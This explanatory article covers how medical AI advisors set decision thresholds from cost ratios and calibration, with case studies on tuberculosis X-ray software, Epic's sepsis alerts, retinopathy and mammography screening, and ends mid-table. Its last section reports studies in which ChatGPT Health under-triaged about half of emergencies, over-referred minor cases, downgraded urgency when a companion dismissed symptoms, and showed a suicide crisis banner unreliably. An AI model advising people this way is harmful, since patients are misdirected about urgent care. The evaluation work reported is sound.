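# How an AI advisor should pick a decision threshold when nobody states the costs

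## What is a decision threshold, and how do costs fix it?

A decision threshold is the probability at or above which an advisor recommends acting and below which it recommends waiting. In medicine, acting can mean a referral, a test or a treatment. The idea is part of decision analysis, which medical researchers began using seriously in the early 1970s to reason about treatment when the diagnosis is uncertain. Statistical risk models and, more recently, AI systems that people consult about their symptoms also need a threshold to turn a probability of disease into a recommendation, even if nobody has written one down.

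A person describes some symptoms to an AI advisor. The advisor puts the probability of a serious condition at 8% and must say whether to see a doctor or wait. Sending a healthy person to the doctor is a false positive, which wastes time and money, causes worry, and perhaps leads to an unpleasant test. Telling an ill person to wait is a false negative, which leaves the illness untreated. Nobody has said how bad either mistake would be.

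### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the person has the condition, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting goes wrong only if the person is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Waiting goes wrong only if the person is ill, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, set up the choice in this form, with the two actions labelled ACT and HOLD. The threshold t is the probability at which the two expected costs are equal:

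(1 − t) × C_FP = t × C_FN

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Above t, waiting costs more on average. Below it, acting does.

Multiplying both costs by the same number leaves the threshold t unchanged, so t depends only on their ratio. If R is the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive, then t = 1 / (1 + R). Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, made the same point for machine learning, noting that a two-by-two table of costs has only one degree of freedom as far as the decision is concerned. Setting a threshold for cancer screening therefore requires a judgment about how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer, but not a price for a missed cancer.

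For the 8% patient, with one false positive as the unit of cost, the numbers come out like this:

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of waiting | Advice at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.08 | Wait |
| 5:1 | 16.7% | 0.92 | 0.40 | Wait |
| 10:1 | 9.1% | 0.92 | 0.80 | Wait |
| 20:1 | 4.8% | 0.92 | 1.60 | Act |

Sending a hundred such people to the doctor produces 92 false alarms, and telling them all to wait produces 8 misses. At a cost ratio of 10:1, the 8 misses are as bad as 80 false alarms, which is fewer than 92, so waiting is better. At 20:1, they are as bad as 160 false alarms, so sending everyone to the doctor is better. The advice changes at the break-even cost ratio, which is 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5 for this patient and (1 − p) / p in general.

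The break-even ratio changes quickly at low probabilities. It is 15.7 at 6%, 11.5 at 8% and 9 at 10%. Someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm should therefore wait at 8% and go at 10%, so a two-percentage-point error in the advisor's estimate could reverse the advice.

### When correct decisions also cost something

Acting is rarely free even when it is right. An operation on a real tumour carries risks, and some patients die despite early detection. With a cost for each of the four outcomes, acting costs p × C_TP + (1 − p) × C_FP on average and waiting costs p × C_FN + (1 − p) × C_TN, where TP and TN stand for true positives and true negatives. Setting the two equal gives

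t = (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP + C_FN − C_TP − C_TN)

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works this through for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The cost of each outcome is the rough percentage of patients who die or suffer severe harm: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one, 5 for surgery on a benign tumour and 0 for leaving a benign tumour alone. Missing a cancer therefore adds 80 to the cost and operating on a benign tumour adds 5, so the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

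The simpler formula would have given 5%, which is nearly the same, but the difference can be large. If patients with detected cancers fared nearly as badly as those with missed ones, with a cost of 75 instead of 15, the threshold would rise to 20%. Even a terrible disease can deserve a high threshold if treatment barely helps. When correct decisions have costs, the cost ratio has to compare the extra cost of a miss over a catch with the extra cost of a false alarm over leaving a healthy person alone. For ADNEX, that ratio is 16:1 instead of 19:1. Elkan adds the condition that the wrong decision must cost more than the right one, whether or not the person has the disease. If referring a healthy person cost no more than leaving them alone, the best policy would be to refer everybody, whatever their probability of disease.

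Doctors know this result as the treatment threshold, which goes back to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer and is usually written harm / (harm + benefit). Harm is the loss from treating a person who does not have the disease, and benefit is the gain from treating a person who does. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives the threshold from the values of the four outcomes, and its formula matches the four-cost formula above term by term. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of a test, which splits the threshold in two. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test first in between.

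The threshold depends on the action being considered. Wynants and colleagues note that invasive surgery would normally call for a higher threshold than an MRI scan. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023) contrasts malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. An advisor should use a much lower threshold for booking an appointment than for starting treatment.

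The formula has limits that matter for symptom advice. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* (Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, 1999) points out that the 1975 model assumes the patient either has one particular illness or does not, and that a well-defined, effective treatment exists. A person with chest pain may have any of several conditions, each with its own costs. Djulbegovic and colleagues identify another assumption, that the values of the outcomes do not change with the probability of disease. This fails when the "disease" is the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot in someone who has already had one. The formula then counts the risk of the clot twice, once as the probability and once as the harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues propose treating the underlying predisposition as certain and comparing the risk of the event with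 a different threshold, the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events that treatment prevents.

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested whether doctors decide this way. They gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, written cases of pulmonary embolism and leukaemia and varied the ratio of benefit to harm. Fewer participants chose to treat as the ratio fell, as the model predicts. But the instructions stated the rule, with a threshold, before the first case, so the result is better evidence that doctors can follow the model than that they do so unprompted. A version of the model that included intuition and regret also fitted their choices better than the version without them.

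### What a threshold does to the error rates

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the rule flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the rule leaves alone. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) were already describing how to pick the cut-off of a diagnostic test according to the costs that concern the physician. The ADNEX results that Wynants and colleagues report show the size of the trade:

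| Threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 16:1 | 98% | 61% |
| 10% | 9:1 | 97% | 70% |
| 20% | 4:1 | 93% | 80% |
| 50% | 1:1 | 76% | 90% |

The model is the same in every row. A claim that an advisor "has 93% sensitivity" therefore means little without the threshold behind it.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots all these pairs, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate (one minus specificity) on the horizontal. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, and the point a system uses is its operating point. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

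The AUC doesn't include costs, so it can't determine which point on the curve to use, but costs and prevalence together can. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* that the slope of the curve at the best operating point equals harm / benefit, divided by the odds of the condition in the population. Among the ADNEX patients, 41% of whom had cancer, a 16:1 ratio of benefit to harm gives a slope of about 0.09, far along the flat upper part of the curve where sensitivity is very high. In a clinic where 4% had cancer, the same ratio would give a slope of 1.5 and an operating point with far fewer false alarms. The probability threshold would still be 6%, but fewer people would reach it.

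### Why the probability has to be calibrated

All of this assumes that the 8% is calibrated. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 8 in 100 people given an 8% risk should turn out to have the condition. A system can rank people very well and still be poorly calibrated, because probabilities can be wrong and still put people in the right order. For example, doubling every risk leaves the ROC curve unchanged but puts many more people over a fixed threshold.

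*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a British validation study of two million patients in which two heart disease risk models had almost the same AUC, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so at the customary 20% threshold it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 would have selected 110.

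The gap can be much wider in an AI model that nobody has adjusted to local patients. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested a small open model on hospital records without training it on the task. It ranked patients by their risk of dying in hospital with an AUC of 0.926, better than conventional models trained on up to 1,000 local cases. But its average predicted risk was 31.2%, and only 2.6% of the patients died. The break-even cost ratio is about 2 for a true risk of 31.2% and about 37 for one of 2.6%, so at a cost ratio of 10:1 the two figures lead to opposite advice. A two-parameter correction fitted to 50 local cases removed most of the error and left the ranking unchanged.

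The threshold rule needs predicted risks to match observed rates at each level of risk, especially near t. A model can be right on average while its high risks are too high and its low ones too low. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, a study of emergency triage in which most of the models ranked patients well but were poorly calibrated, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) suggest a way around this problem for anyone who has local cases with known outcomes. They choose the cut-off on the model's raw scores that gives the lowest total cost in a sample of reviewed cases. This method works as long as the relation between score and outcome stays the same, and it still requires a cost ratio.

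### A fact, a value and a hidden assumption

The advice to the 8% patient thus rests on a factual claim, the probability, and a value judgement, the cost ratio. Patient outcomes can test the first but can't settle the second. Two clinicians can agree on the 8% and give opposite advice, as Yamin and colleagues note in the triage study, without either making a mistake. Yamin and colleagues see no universally correct weighting of the costs, since a crowded city emergency department and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different ones. The cost ratio does depend partly on facts, such as how often surgery on a benign tumour causes serious complications. But how much a complication should count against a delayed diagnosis is a value judgement, and Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, object to thresholds built into diagnostic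 AI because patients differ on it.

Advice that leaves out the costs still assumes something about them. Telling the 8% patient to wait is right only if that patient's cost ratio is below 11.5, and above 11.5 the right advice is to act. Rules that look free of values also assume a ratio. Going with the more likely outcome means using a threshold of 50%, which Elkan identifies as the implicit setting of standard classifiers, and it treats a missed serious illness as no worse than a needless appointment. Using the prevalence among the ADNEX patients, 41%, as the threshold would imply a ratio of about 1.4:1. Language models that give advice without stated costs also behave as if they were using some ratio, which differs from model to model.

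Sometimes the advice is the same across the plausible range of costs. For severe illness, Wynants and colleagues regard 50% as the usual upper limit on a sensible threshold, and in their cancer example a risk-averse person might go as low as 1%. Those limits correspond to cost ratios of 1:1 and 99:1. A person with a 0.5% probability has a break-even ratio of 199 and should wait under any ratio in that range, while a person at 60% should act under all of them. At 8% the break-even ratio is 11.5, which is inside the range, so the advice depends on the unstated costs.

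An AI advisor that hasn't been told the costs has four broad options. It can use the threshold from a clinical guideline, if one exists for the condition and action. It can ask the person how they would weigh a miss against a false alarm. It can show what would follow at a range of thresholds and leave the choice open, perhaps using net benefit, which subtracts weighted false positives from true positives. Or it can abstain from making a recommendation and, where possible, hand the decision to a clinician.

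## How do diagnostic AI systems in use get their thresholds?

Most developers of diagnostic AI choose a threshold with a rule about accuracy or workload, and they rarely start from costs. The rule still implies a cost ratio, the one that best explains the system's decisions. If the system's probabilities are calibrated, this is the break-even ratio for a person whose probability is exactly the threshold t, or (1 − t) / t.

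### Rules that leave out the costs

The simplest rule is a cut-off of 0.5, which treats a false positive and a false negative as equally bad. For a calibrated model, it gives the fewest total errors, so it appeals to anyone who judges a system by the percentage of cases it gets right.

Many developers use the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and pick the threshold that makes it largest. The index gives equal weight to two percentages that come from groups of different sizes. Let π be the prevalence and N the number of people assessed. Lowering the threshold to include one more person, whose risk is t, raises sensitivity by t / (Nπ) on average and lowers specificity by (1 − t) / (N(1 − π)). These changes are equal when t = π, so for a calibrated model the Youden threshold is the prevalence. The implied ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false alarm is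 then (1 − π) / π, which is 1.4:1 for the ADNEX patients but 32:1 in a screening programme where 3% of people have the disease. The index therefore gives more weight to a miss the rarer the disease is, although rarity doesn't make a miss any worse for the patient.

Developers of screening tools often fix the sensitivity, say at 95%, and accept whatever specificity results. The implied ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false alarm then depends on how predicted risks are spread among people who have the disease. ADNEX reaches 97% sensitivity at a threshold of 10% and 98% at a threshold of 6%, so one more percentage point moves the implied ratio from 9:1 to 16:1. At high sensitivity, the few ill patients still missed look much like healthy ones, so finding each of them adds many false alarms. A better model will usually reach the same sensitivity at a higher threshold, so an upgrade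 can lower the implied ratio without anyone deciding that misses matter less.

The last common rule is to set the threshold by budget. If the clinic can follow up 30 people a day, the system flags the 30 with the highest scores. The implied cost ratio then depends on the risk of the thirtieth person, which changes from day to day. During an outbreak, the thirtieth person may have a risk of 40%, and the thirty-first, at 39%, gets no test. There is still a good argument for this rule. If the clinic can't do more than 30 tests, testing a healthy person uses up a place that an ill person needed, so false positives do more harm on a busy day, and testing the people at highest risk finds the most cases. But this argument takes the budget as given, when somebody decided how many tests to pay for.

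The ADNEX results that Wynants and colleagues report show how much the choice of rule can matter. The table below converts their figures into outcomes for 1,000 patients, 410 of them with cancer. The last column uses their estimates that 100 missed cancers lead to 80 extra patients being harmed, and 100 unneeded operations lead to 5. It shows how many more patients would die or suffer severe harm than if every decision were correct.

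| Threshold | Rule that leads to it | Implied cost ratio | Missed cancers | Unneeded operations | Extra patients severely harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Estimated costs of the four outcomes | 16:1 | 8 | 230 | 18 |
| 20% | Sensitivity target of 93% | 4:1 | 29 | 118 | 29 |
| 31% | Fewest errors in this dataset | 2.2:1 | 49 | 89 | 44 |
| 41% | Prevalence | 1.4:1 | 70 | 71 | 59 |
| 50% | More likely than not | 1:1 | 98 | 59 | 82 |

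Compared with the 6% threshold, a 50% threshold would spare 171 patients an operation but miss 90 more cancers. On these estimates, about 64 more patients in every 1,000 would die or suffer severe harm. The estimates are rough, but even if a missed cancer did only half as much extra damage, the 50% threshold would still harm almost three times as many patients as the 6% one.

The 31% row looks odd because a calibrated model should make the fewest errors at 50%, but ADNEX underestimated risk in the middle of its range. The reported sensitivities and specificities imply that roughly 60% of the patients with predicted risks between 31% and 50% had cancer. This miscalibration also explains why, among the thresholds in the table, the Youden index is highest at 20% and 31% rather than at the prevalence. A threshold that a developer tunes on one dataset therefore reflects the model's miscalibration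 and chance features of the sample, as well as the implied costs.

### Three myths about thresholds

Wynants and colleagues argue against three beliefs that they think lead to bad thresholds, including the belief that a statistician can calculate the best threshold directly from the data. The data contain no costs, and a second sample from the same population may give a different optimum, particularly if the samples are small. Costs also vary between health systems. Where the waiting list for specialist care is long, a false positive delays treatment for someone who needs it, so the threshold should be higher than elsewhere.

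Wynants and colleagues recommend reporting a model's results over a range of reasonable thresholds, rather than treating one threshold as part of the model, as some people do. They would settle on a single threshold only after the model has passed validation and somebody has analysed the costs. To find the range, they suggest asking for the largest and smallest number of false positives that one would tolerate to find one true positive, which is much easier to answer than a question about the exact cost ratio.

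Wynants and colleagues also reject the idea that risk groups are more useful than the risks themselves. A woman with a 30% risk of cancer may be labeled "low risk" because 30% is below the threshold, and she and her doctor might act differently if they saw the number. Couples who have trouble conceiving can use an estimate of their chance of pregnancy even though the models are only moderately good at distinguishing couples who will conceive from those who won't. The exception is emergencies, where nobody has time to deliberate and a risk group with a recommendation attached is more practical.

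### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis screening is the best-documented case of users setting the threshold themselves. Software scores a chest X-ray, usually from 0 to 100, and people whose score is above a chosen threshold go on to a laboratory test of their sputum. The World Health Organization (WHO) conditionally recommends, based on low-certainty evidence, that such software may replace human readers for people aged 15 and over. Its experts' review of the evaluations found that accuracy varied substantially between settings, even with the same product at the same threshold. WHO therefore tells programmes to calibrate the threshold for each setting and population, and advises them to keep monitoring how many images the software marks as abnormal and how many of those people turn out to have tuberculosis.

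Software updates are another reason to recalibrate. In preliminary figures from Stop TB Partnership training material, version 6 of a product called CAD4TB caught 97% of cases and saved 30% of the laboratory tests at a threshold score of 50. At the same score, version 7 caught 90% and saved 52%. A programme that installed the update without changing its threshold would have started missing more cases.

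Programmes are usually advised to calibrate to a sensitivity target. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) says WHO advises programmes to choose a target that suits their context and then find the score that achieves it locally. The paper calls the threshold a programme decision as well as a technical one, because a lower threshold means more laboratory tests. Setting a target still doesn't specify how many tests are worth running to find one case.

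*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process of setting a threshold in one programme. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was screening people for TB from a truck in Tondo, a very crowded district of Manila, and began using the software CAD4TB version 7 in late 2022. Before that, radiologists on site had sent 224 of 641 people (35%) for a laboratory test. The team ran the software on the same 641 X-rays, and the 224th highest score was 27. It set the starting threshold slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.

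The laboratory could take only about 30 referrals a day from the software, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most 35% of them. In the first two weeks it referred 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. After nearly eight months, the team found that only 1.5% of tests on people who scored 28 to 31 were positive, compared with 3.5% for scores of 32 to 35, and raised the threshold again, to 32.

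Nobody in Manila stated a cost ratio, but the team's choices imply one. Carnimeo and colleagues report how many tests and confirmed cases lay above each score, so we can count how many negative tests each increase in the threshold would have avoided for every case it missed.

| Raising the threshold | Tests saved | Cases missed | Negative tests saved per missed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 28 to 32 | 402 | 7 | 56 |
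| From 32 to 40 | 561 | 19 | 29 |
| From 40 to 50 | 401 | 23 | 16 |
| From 50 to 60 | 215 | 39 | 4.5 |

The team took only the first step, which avoided 56 negative tests for each case missed. The next step would have avoided only 29, so on this reading the team's implied cost ratio is between 29:1 and 56:1. The manufacturer had recommended a threshold of 60, which would have missed 88 of the 340 cases. Not testing people who scored 50 to 59 would make sense only if a missed case were less than 4.5 times as bad as a needless test. The programme's threshold therefore implies a weight on missed cases at least six times that implied by the manufacturer's.

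These figures rest on few cases, only seven in the first step. They also leave out most people who scored below 28, because those people were tested only if they reported symptoms or a radiologist overrode the software. The number of cases among those left out is therefore unknown. The ratio reflects the laboratory's limited capacity as much as anyone's values. The programme bought two more testing machines along the way, and some staff said they would have liked to test people below the threshold but that it "uses resources". Staff also thought a miss was tolerable partly because a person with tuberculosis would probably come back with worse symptoms. An advisor that used the Manila threshold for people who were unlikely to come back would underestimate the harm of a miss.

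### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records in many American hospitals, released a model that scores patients for their risk of it. In an early check, researchers at Michigan Medicine found that the model scored a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% on Epic's fact sheet, according to the Becker's Hospital Review article *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research which found that, at standard alert thresholds, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients and 12% of its alerts were correct.

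Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better at every site. To compare the sites, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

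| Health system | Score that catches 60% | AUC | Specificity | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 6.7 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 2.8 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 3.0 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 4.0 |

Hospitals still need to choose a threshold locally after adjusting the model to their own patients. All four systems had done this before the study began, and their thresholds still ranged from 14 to 37. A hospital in Michigan that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. According to TechTarget, an Epic spokesperson answered criticism about differences between sites by pointing to the new model's local adjustment and to this validation.

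Epic suggests a threshold score of 25 for a first evaluation, after which each health system chooses its own. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested that threshold on 31,951 stays in three hospitals near Boston, using the version of the model without local adjustment. The model caught 62% of the sepsis cases, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score is not a probability, so the formula t = 1 / (1 + R) can't convert a threshold of 25 into a cost ratio. The alert results do give a lower limit on that ratio. There were about six false alerts for every true one, so the benefit of a true alert must be at least six times the harm of a false one for the system to be better than no alerts. The ratio implied for a patient right at the threshold is higher, because that patient has a lower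 risk than the average flagged patient.

The limit depends on what counts as one false alarm. Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Tuttle and colleagues also judged the predictions hour by hour, asking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, and found 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse who answers each alert experiences something closer to this hourly figure. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do, lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later correct one. A hospital setting a cost ratio for sepsis therefore has to decide whether the ratio applies to each patient or each alert.

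The benefit of a correct alert is also smaller than the benefit of treating sepsis, since doctors often notice sepsis without help. Wong and colleagues measured how far correct alerts came ahead of the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, and the median lead ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours in Michigan. The benefit of a correct alert comes from those extra hours, so a given number of false alarms is harder to justify where the lead is short.

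One threshold can also give very different error rates in different groups. In the Boston hospitals, a threshold score of 25 caught 35% of sepsis cases among patients under 34 and 67% among those over 69, while specificity was 99% in the younger group and 68% in the older. Among flagged patients, 23% of the younger group and 14% of the older group had sepsis, so this evidence doesn't show that younger patients were flagged too readily or older patients too rarely. Lowering the threshold for younger patients until both groups had the same sensitivity would mean flagging younger patients at much lower risk, which implies that missing sepsis is worse in a 30-year-old than in a 75-year-old. A hospital may make that judgment, but it should do so openly.

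### Diabetic retinopathy and fixed accuracy targets

Some systems give clinics no threshold to choose. Primary care clinics use IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, to check photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Its output is an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the screening in a year, and no clinician interprets the images. Before the trial that supported the authorisation, the investigators set targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues reported in 2018 that the system had exceeded both, with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity.

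A pair of targets rules out a poor system but doesn't set a cost ratio. We can still work out which patients the advice suits. Suppose that 200 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have the disease. At the accuracy measured in the trial, the system would refer 174 of them and miss 26, and it would also refer 74 of the 800 healthy patients. About 3.4% of the patients it told to wait would have the disease, which gives a break-even cost ratio of 28:1. A patient who thinks a missed case is 50 times as bad as a needless visit to an eye specialist should therefore make the visit whatever the system recommends. For most people, a ratio below 28:1 may well be reasonable when the next screening is only a year away. If the clinic's patients rarely came back, a miss would do more harm, but the built-in threshold would not change.

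### Mammography

In breast screening, the AI's threshold often determines how many radiologists read a mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support, in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, two read those scored 10, and radiologists decided whom to recall. AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%, about what one would expect if one mammogram in ten got a second reader, so the cut-off works much like a limit on radiologists' workload.

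In the trial, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while false positives rose from 1.4% to 1.5%. That is about one more false alarm per 1,000 women for 1.4 more cancers detected, which is worthwhile at almost any cost ratio. Slightly fewer cancers also appeared between screening rounds with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), according to results published in 2026. Moving a threshold along a fixed ROC curve can't produce a gain like this. AI support gave radiologists a better curve, so the trial is little help in deciding where on that curve they should be.

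A system with better overall metrics can still be worse at the threshold that matters. Mass General Research Institute's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision-Making* describes a comparison of two cancer-screening systems that the US regulator had cleared. The one that scored better overall was less safe under the strictest safety requirements.

In a Moscow study, *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) tried to choose the mammography threshold by weighing benefits. They wanted an alternative to the Youden index because they considered a missed cancer much worse than a repeat examination. They analysed mammograms from 663,606 women that three commercial AI products had scored. Radiologists had rated 2.9% of them as suspicious, and the study used those ratings as the correct answers. On average,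 the new method raised sensitivity from 64% to 87% and lowered specificity from 80% to 49%. False positives therefore rose, as the article's discussion confirms, although its abstract describes a threefold reduction.

A more basic problem is that nothing in the article connects the method's threshold to how bad a miss is. Standard net benefit weights false positives by the odds of the threshold, so anyone using it must first supply a threshold or a cost ratio. Pamova and colleagues replaced it with two formulas and set the threshold where the two curves cross. One formula subtracts women whom the system correctly cleared, as if clearing them were a loss, and the other adds false positives as if they were a gain.

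The article gives costs in roubles. They played no part in setting the thresholds, but they allow a rough check. Per 1,000 women, the new thresholds would catch about 7 more suspicious cases and cause about 300 more false alarms, or 45 for each extra case. A false alarm costs the health system at most 4,886 roubles. Treating stage 3 cancer costs about 248,000 roubles more than treating stage 1, about as much as 51 false alarms. On treatment costs alone, the new thresholds would barely pay for themselves even if every extra case were a cancer that would otherwise have reached stage 3. Many suspicious mammograms turn out not to show cancer. The calculation also leaves out the harm late diagnosis does to the woman, which is the main reason to screen. Including that harm could easily justify the lower thresholds, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give it.

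### Deriving a threshold from benefit and harm

Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, made that missing judgement explicit for a different kind of decision. Some clinical AI systems search a patient's records for relevant passages before they answer a question. A mathematical correction that takes little computation improves the search in some of these systems and worsens it in others. Mikkelsen asked how probable it must be that the correction will help before a hospital should install it without testing, so the threshold applies to the probability that the system improves rather than the probability that a patient is ill.

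As with a disease threshold, if the correction costs almost nothing to install, the hospital should install it when the probability of benefit exceeds h / (b + h), where b is how much it improves the search when it helps and h is how much it worsens the search when it harms. Among 13 test configurations, the correction helped 6 and harmed 7, by nearly equal amounts on average (0.0757 and 0.0766 on a standard measure of search quality), so the threshold is 0.50. In Mikkelsen's model, about €344 million of value was at stake over five years, and the correction cost €1,468 to install. Changing the total value hardly moved the threshold, because it scaled the benefits and harms together.

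The threshold changed a great deal with the relative value of benefit and harm. The 0.50 assumes that an improvement in search does patients as much good as an equal deterioration does them harm. If the benefit counts for only a quarter as much as the harm, the threshold rises to 0.80, and if it counts for four times as much, it falls to 0.20. Mikkelsen had no clinical evidence about which weighting is right and presented the whole range. The base case keeps the old 0.5 cut-off and its equal weights, but readers can now see the assumption and change it.

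Agreeing on a threshold would not have settled the decision, because nobody knew the probability to compare with it. Mikkelsen reviewed published descriptions of 55 systems but could not tell from them how many would benefit from the correction. Testing on a hospital's own records would help, but only with enough of them. When the correction did harm, tests on samples of 10 documents wrongly approved it in about two-thirds of cases, compared with fewer than 3% for samples of 75.

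## What thresholds do language models apply when no costs are stated?

Researchers have to infer a general-purpose chatbot's threshold from the advice it writes in response to descriptions of symptoms, because it has no threshold setting to look up. Much of the evidence comes from one set of test cases, which clinicians wrote to evaluate OpenAI's ChatGPT Health soon after its launch in January 2026.

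### The stress test of ChatGPT Health

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published the test in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the team wrote 60 clinical vignettes from 21 specialties, ranging from minor complaints to emergencies. Three physicians decided how urgent each one was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The team made 16 versions of each vignette, for a total of 960 conversations, varying the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as having no insurance. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of care: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

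In 64 of the conversations, the physicians had agreed that the emergency department was the only appropriate level of care. ChatGPT Health chose a lower level in 33 of them (51.6%), though it did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health also told 64% of the patients who only needed to rest at home to do more, such as book an appointment.

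A scale with four levels has three thresholds, each with its own costs, so an advisor can be too cautious about one action and not cautious enough about another. Judging by these errors, ChatGPT Health seems to have had a low threshold for advising people to see a doctor at all and a high one for sending them to the emergency department. An overall accuracy figure would not show either fault.

The advice also depended on how other people in the story reacted. When someone played down the symptoms, the chatbot's recommendations shifted towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). Race, gender and access to care had no significant effect. A friend's reassurance is weak evidence about an illness. It may have lowered the chatbot's estimate of the risk or raised its threshold for recommending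 urgent care, and we can't tell which from the recommendations alone.

OpenAI designed the chatbot to show a crisis-line banner to users at high risk of suicide, but the banner appeared in only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, according to Healthcare Brew. Mount Sinai adds that it appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than in cases where users described how they would hurt themselves. Moving the threshold couldn't correct that order, because any threshold flags the cases with the highest estimated risk first.

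OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". This objection has some merit, because the prompt told the chatbot to pick a level even if it would normally ask a question first.

### How the answer format changes the result

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format mattered. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in the researchers' region, so they gave the 60 vignettes, without the 16 variations, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original prompt, but also rewrote each vignette in a patient's own words and asked for either an ordinary written answer or a single letter.

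They also looked at where the 51.6% came from. The 64 emergencies are four vignettes in 16 versions each. Two vignettes describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each condition appears once with test results and once without. The asthma patient accounted for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 errors, leaving five errors in 32 conversations about ketoacidosis, a much lower error rate than the overall 51.6%. The asthma patient could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and the physician who audited the re-test didn't agree that this patient had to go to the emergency department.

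The table shows how many of 12 answers, two from each model, recommended the emergency department. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, classified the written answers. A range means they disagreed.

| Case | Original prompt | Patient's words, written answer | Patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3–6 | 12 |
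| Asthma, with test results | 12 | 7–8 | 12 |
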